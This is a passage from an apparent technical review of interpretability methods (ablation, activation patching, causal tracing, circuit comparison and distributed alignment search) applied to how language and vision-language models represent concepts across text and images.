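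Experimenters can also remove a component while holding later ones at their original outputs. If the loss grows, the held components were responsible for some of the repair. This requires storing the original activations and doing at least one extra run for each set of components. It is better to hold only the suspected backups, because holding every later component would also block the removed component's normal effects through them, leaving only its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed, which separates rescaling from changes in other components, and replacing an activation only along chosen paths. All these methods can put the network in a state that no real input produces, so an unusually large loss can be partly an artefact.

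Joint ablation requires knowing which backups to remove. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for them by measuring the effect of removing each candidate both in the intact network and after removing a chosen set of components, such as the name movers. They rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. They also prove that measuring each component only in the intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

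In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Holding the known backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, while holding the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, so the list of known backups may be incomplete.

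The search needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, which is practical for attention heads but takes a lot of compute for hundreds of thousands of neurons. It also worked less well beyond this example. In twelve tests on four types of attention head, the ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Joint ablation can also cause general damage. When Gong and colleagues instead chose the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed, ablating those heads disturbed predictions on unrelated text about three times as much. A joint ablation of a suspected hub and its backups therefore needs its own comparison tasks and matched random sets.

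Researchers who have no particular set in mind can test pairs for interaction. If $\ell_u$ and $\ell_v$ are the losses from removing two components separately and $\ell_{uv}$ the loss from removing both, their interaction is

$$I_{uv} = \ell_{uv} - \ell_u - \ell_v.$$

In the recording example, the interaction is $7.0 - 0.5 - 1.0 = 5.5$. A positive value means that the two components can partly replace each other, if the measure is something like the logit difference. With accuracy, a threshold can also produce a positive value. The number of pairs to test grows quickly, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776. Testing pairs also misses some redundancy. If any one of three components is enough for the right answer, removing any two causes no loss, so every pair has an interaction of zero.

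## Swapping activations and circuits between input types

Ablation can show that a network needs a component to recognise dogs in both photographs and text, but the component might still represent "dog" differently in the two cases. Activation patching can test whether it does. An experimenter replaces what the component computed for one input with what it computed for another, and checks whether the network's answer changes to match the second input.

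### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

The usual experiment takes three runs. In the clean run, the network sees a photograph of a dog and answers correctly. In the corrupted run, the experimenter changes the photograph so that the network no longer gives that answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that one activation comes from the clean run. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes $\Delta$ for the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and defines an indirect and a total effect:

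$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}, \qquad \mathrm{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 6 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, patching the component restores 4 of the 8 points lost, or half.

That paper corrupts photographs by adding enough random noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. Replacing the dog with a cat is more informative for studying a concept, because then only components that respond differently to dogs and cats can help restore the answer. With noise, a component that only detects that the picture contains an animal can also help.

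Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give a different result. Suppose two heads both pass on "dog" and either alone is enough for the right answer. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying one head's corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still passes on "dog". *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) therefore patches in both directions. The two runs use the same altered image, such as a blue strawberry, but one prompt calls for the colour in the picture and the other for the object's usual colour. One measure is how often patching changes the top answer, for example from red to blue.

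### Putting the word "dog" into a photograph of a cat

In the cross-modal version, the model receives a text about a dog in one run and a photograph of a cat in the other, and both runs end with the same question. The experimenter copies an activation from the text run into the image run. If the answer changes to "dog", later layers can use an activation from text in place of one from a photograph.

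Ablation can't show whether a component encodes a concept the same way in both modalities. If the component serves both but encodes "dog" differently in each, ablating it looks like removing a hub, while swapping its activations between modalities leads to a wrong or meaningless answer. But a successful swap doesn't show that recognition depends on the component, because swapping, like steering, can work through a pathway that the network seldom uses for real photographs.

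Researchers already make equivalent swaps between languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses prompts that ask a model to translate a single word, and copies activations from one prompt over those in another. If the model then produces the first prompt's concept in the second prompt's output language, the copied activations carried the concept separately from the language.

Photographs make the swap harder because the word "dog" may take up one token, while a dog in a photograph covers dozens. The last token of the question is the easiest place to swap, since it exists in both runs. At the image tokens, the experimenter has to choose which ones to overwrite. Replacing an image token's vector with a whole text vector also removes whatever is common to all images, which could disrupt the run even if the two modalities represent "dog" identically. Adding only the difference between the text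 vectors for "dog" and "cat" is safer. To rule out simple copying of the word, the experimenter should ask about something other than the animal's name, such as whether it barks.

Activations can also carry information about the task. Song and colleagues found that, when the question comes before the image, an object's image tokens encode whether the question is about that object. Adding or removing this signal changed the answer to about 60% of counting questions and nearly always changed it in two other tasks. If the question in the text run is about the dog but the question in the image run isn't about the cat, the swap may transfer this signal along with the animal's identity. Using the same question in both runs, worded so that it refers to both animals, avoids the problem.

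### Causal tracing and editing

Causal tracing is activation patching that corrupts the input with noise. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to find where a text-only model retrieves facts. They added noise to the subject's name in a prompt, then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the name. They then edited the weights of one such block, which changed what the model stated. Basu and colleagues adapted the method to vision-language models in 2024 and found the most important blocks in much earlier layers.

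In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared edits at different layers and found that a layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well an edit there would work. This is less surprising given that tracing measures which activations carry a fact in an ordinary run, while an edit at another layer can still write a new fact into the same residual stream. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the network normally stores a fact or concept.

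Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, used related methods to study why models often answer questions about something less accurately when it is shown in a picture than when it is named in text. They compared vision-language models with the language models underlying them, counting only pictures that the vision-language model had identified correctly. Of 14 vision-language models, 11 did worse from pictures than their language models did from text. LLaVA-MORE, for example, answered 23% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for its language model.

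The language models recalled facts using the early layers at the tokens of the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last token. In three LLaVA-style models, only the middle-to-late layers at the last token mattered when the input was a picture. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, used both sets of layers for pictures as well. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-style models recognise the subject too late for the early layers to retrieve facts about it. This is hard to reconcile with Basu and colleagues' finding that early layers matter, though the two studies used different questions and scoring methods.

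Venhoff and colleagues then tried a cross-modal swap on questions that a language model had answered correctly from the name but the LLaVA-style model had answered wrongly from the picture. They copied the language model's early feed-forward outputs at the name into the picture run. This recovered 35% of the accuracy difference on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions.

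That comparison favours the chosen positions, because the researchers picked the position where gradients predicted the largest shift towards the language model's answer. The copied outputs may also have contained the fact itself, such as "Argentina", not just the identity of a glacier there. The experiment shows that later layers can use outputs copied from text while the model processes a picture. It doesn't show that pictures produce similar activations, and the other results suggest that they don't in these three models. It also doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because the random baseline varied the position but not the layer, and copying activations is different from editing weights.

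### Finding a circuit for each modality

Nikankin and colleagues compared the components that three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) use for the same task in text and in images. The five tasks were counting objects, adding or multiplying two numbers, naming the colour of an object in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. For arithmetic, for example, the image showed the written calculation.

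The researchers looked for the circuit behind each version, with attention heads and single neurons at particular token positions as components. Patching each component separately would have taken too many runs, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a few gradients. For a prompt $p$ and a counterfactual prompt $p'$ with a different answer, the score of component $u$ is

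$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u)\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}_i}{\partial a_u} \right|.$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and $\mathrm{LD}_i$ is the logit difference between their answers at the $i$-th of $k = 5$ steps from the embeddings of $p'$ to those of $p$. A component whose activation changes by 3, with an average gradient of −0.4, scores 1.2. Averaging over several steps helps because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even if the full change would alter the answer. The score is an absolute value, so components that work against the right answer can also score highly.

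Nikankin and colleagues then added components from the top of the ranking until the circuit reproduced most of the model's performance. They gave every component outside the circuit its activation from the counterfactual prompt and measured faithfulness with the same formula as MIB. If the logit difference is 5 for the full model, −4 with every component replaced and 3.2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is $(3.2 + 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.8$. They used the smallest circuit whose faithfulness exceeded 0.8 on prompts not used in the selection. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images.

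### How much the circuits share

To compare two circuits, they computed the Jaccard index, here written as IoU, and corrected it for chance:

$$\mathrm{NIoU} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}.$$

The normalised overlap is 0 when two circuits share as many components as expected from random circuits of the same sizes, and 1 when they are identical. Overall, the text and image circuits shared 18% of their components on average. The normalised overlap was close to zero at the data positions (the image or the equivalent text), 12% at the question and 38% at the last token.

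Unequal circuit sizes limit how high this score can go. Random circuits with 7% and 15% of the components would overlap by about 0.05. If the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would be $7/15$, or 0.47, and the normalised score only 0.44. Image circuits are larger mainly because images have more tokens, so the limit probably matters less at the question and the last token. Even so, 18% shouldn't be judged against a maximum of 100%.

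Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts of the image and text circuits. In one test, they ran image prompts with the text circuit's components at the question positions and the image circuit's components at the data and answer positions. Faithfulness stayed high, as it did when they swapped the components at the last token. Swapping the components at the data positions lowered faithfulness to the level of random components.

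This swap tests whether components chosen for one modality can perform the same function in the other. Unlike the "dog" and "cat" experiment, it doesn't move any activations from a text run to an image run. The components are interchangeable at the question positions, although the two sets share few members. The models therefore seem to have several sets of components that can process a question, and ablating only one set could easily make it look unimportant.

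The swap at the last token is weaker evidence for a hub, because components that only help output a number or a colour should work for both versions of a task.

### Shared representations without shared components

Nikankin and colleagues also found that image tokens gradually come to resemble the tokens of the equivalent text, with the highest similarities in later layers. This result and the near-zero overlap at the data positions resemble the earlier example of two separate groups of neurons that write the same direction into the residual stream. The two findings are consistent with a shared space, but they are evidence against a shared component that recognises a dog at both the image tokens and the word "dog".

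This result doesn't rule out a hub elsewhere. Information about the dog reaches the question and last-token positions, where the circuits do overlap. Models may also differ, since *Who Wins the Conflict?* found far more overlap at the question in audio-language models. Findings also depend on the size of the components compared. Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B used early layers for both pictures and names, while Nikankin and colleagues found almost no common heads or neurons at the data positions in the same model. Both can be right, because two tasks can use the same layer without sharing any of its neurons.

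Image activations may come to resemble text activations only after the model has passed information from them to other positions. If so, making the later activations available earlier might improve accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues tested this with back-patching: they recorded image activations in later layers, then ran the model again and inserted them at earlier layers. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text.

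They tried hundreds of combinations of layers for each task and reported the best, so part of the gain is probably luck. To test whether the extra processing alone explained the gain, they also back-patched the text versions, which improved less than the image versions in about 79% of cases. But text accuracy was often already high, which left little room to improve. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, answered 99.2% of the arithmetic questions correctly from text and 67.6% from images. Back-patching improved Qwen2-VL-7B's factual recall by only 0.3 points, and Venhoff and colleagues found that on similar questions, back-patching recovered less than copying text activations to random positions.

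In a smaller study, *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about how image tokens develop. They moved activations in PaliGemma from layers 2–4 to layers 15–17. Moving image activations hardly changed the output (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.20), while moving text activations changed it drastically (34.23). The researchers take this as proof that image representations change little or not at all between those layers.

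Another explanation is that the last layers no longer need the image tokens, just as they no longer needed the audio tokens in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The result would then be the same however much the image tokens had changed. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text positions include the last token, from which the model computes its answer. Replacing that token's activation in a late layer with one from an early layer would probably ruin the output.

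### Searching for a direction to swap

A concept may lie along a direction that matches no single neuron or head. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which direction or subspace to swap. In one dimension, with $v$ a vector of length 1, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot v\big)\, v.$$

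This gives the base run the source run's value along $v$ and leaves every other direction unchanged. The researchers write a simple algorithm they think the network implements, and work out what the algorithm would output if one of its variables took its value from the source input. They then adjust $v$ by gradient descent until the patched network gives the same outputs. They score the result on new inputs by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

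The 2023 paper tested the method on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The method found a subspace with a score of 100%. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that a search over sets of neurons had not found a comparable match in this network. For a hub, the algorithm would have a single variable for the animal, which either a photograph or a sentence could set.

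### How a swapped direction can mislead

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a way in which such a search can find a direction that the network doesn't use. Suppose that dogs and cats differ along a direction $d$, which later layers ignore. Another direction, $s$, can change the answer but has the same value for dogs and cats. The two are perpendicular. If the search settles on $v = (d + s)/\sqrt{2}$, and a dog's value on $d$ is 4 higher than a cat's, swapping along $v$ changes the cat's activation by

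$$\big(4d \cdot v\big)\, v = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{d + s}{\sqrt{2}} = 2d + 2s.$$

The activation has moved by 2 along $s$, which may be enough to change the answer to "dog", even though $s$ did not distinguish dogs from cats and the network did not use $d$.

Wu, Geiger and others replied that a direction can be genuine even if it includes a part that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that the direction along which earlier layers write a concept need not be perpendicular to everything that later layers ignore. This seems right, because nothing restricts earlier layers to writing along directions that later layers read. The important question is whether dogs and cats differ along $s$ in ordinary runs. In the example they don't, so swapping along $s$ alone has no effect, and neither does swapping the whole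 activation. It is suspicious if swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation that contains it.

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise even when both directions are active in normal use and belong to unrelated concepts. The paper trained a swap on a made-up rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A language model trained on English has no reason to follow this rule, and every subject in the test sentences was singular. The swap still changed which verb form the model preferred, by linking a direction that separates subjects by gender to one that controls the number of the verb.

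The paper's other example tests the plausible hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B represents the carried one separately when it adds 27 and 64. If it does, replacing that variable with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A swap that only rotated the activations couldn't do this reliably, but one that also stretched two of the rotated dimensions could. Yet removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. Sutter and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the model doesn't use the two dimensions, but not conclusive evidence, because other components may have compensated for their removal.

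### The 2025 debate about what a match proves

An earlier paper from an overlapping group, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), raised a more general objection. It proves that if researchers may transform activations in any reversible way before swapping them, then under fairly weak assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. In experiments with a flexible nonlinear transformation, Sutter, Minder and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

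These scores came from held-out examples, so testing on new inputs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The flexible transformation can do much of the computation itself, as a flexible probe can. Rotations were more informative because, on the same task in a model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only after full training. Running the same search on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control, much like training a probe on random labels.

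Geiger and colleagues defend the method but accept that its results depend on which transformations researchers allow. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if the two respond to interventions in corresponding ways, given a suitable class of transformations. They argue that the choice of class is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. They find the field's usual choice, linear transformations, somewhat plausible because later parts of a system can easily read information in linear form. A match is therefore useful evidence when the transformation is simple and the match predicts something new, though simplicity alone isn't enough, as *Parasite Features* shows.

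The risk is greater across modalities. A direction trained on swaps from sentences to photographs can combine one direction that separates sentences about dogs from sentences about cats with another that changes answers about photographs. The swap would then work even if the network represented "dog" completely differently in the two modalities.

Learning the direction from photographs alone would avoid this, because including a direction that varies only in text would not improve swaps between photographs. Researchers can then keep the direction fixed and copy values along it from sentences into photograph runs, after correcting for any constant difference between the modalities. If the answer changes from "cat" to "dog", sentences about dogs and cats must also differ along the direction that affects answers about photographs. Removing the same direction, with the controls for compensation,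 would test whether the network needs it.
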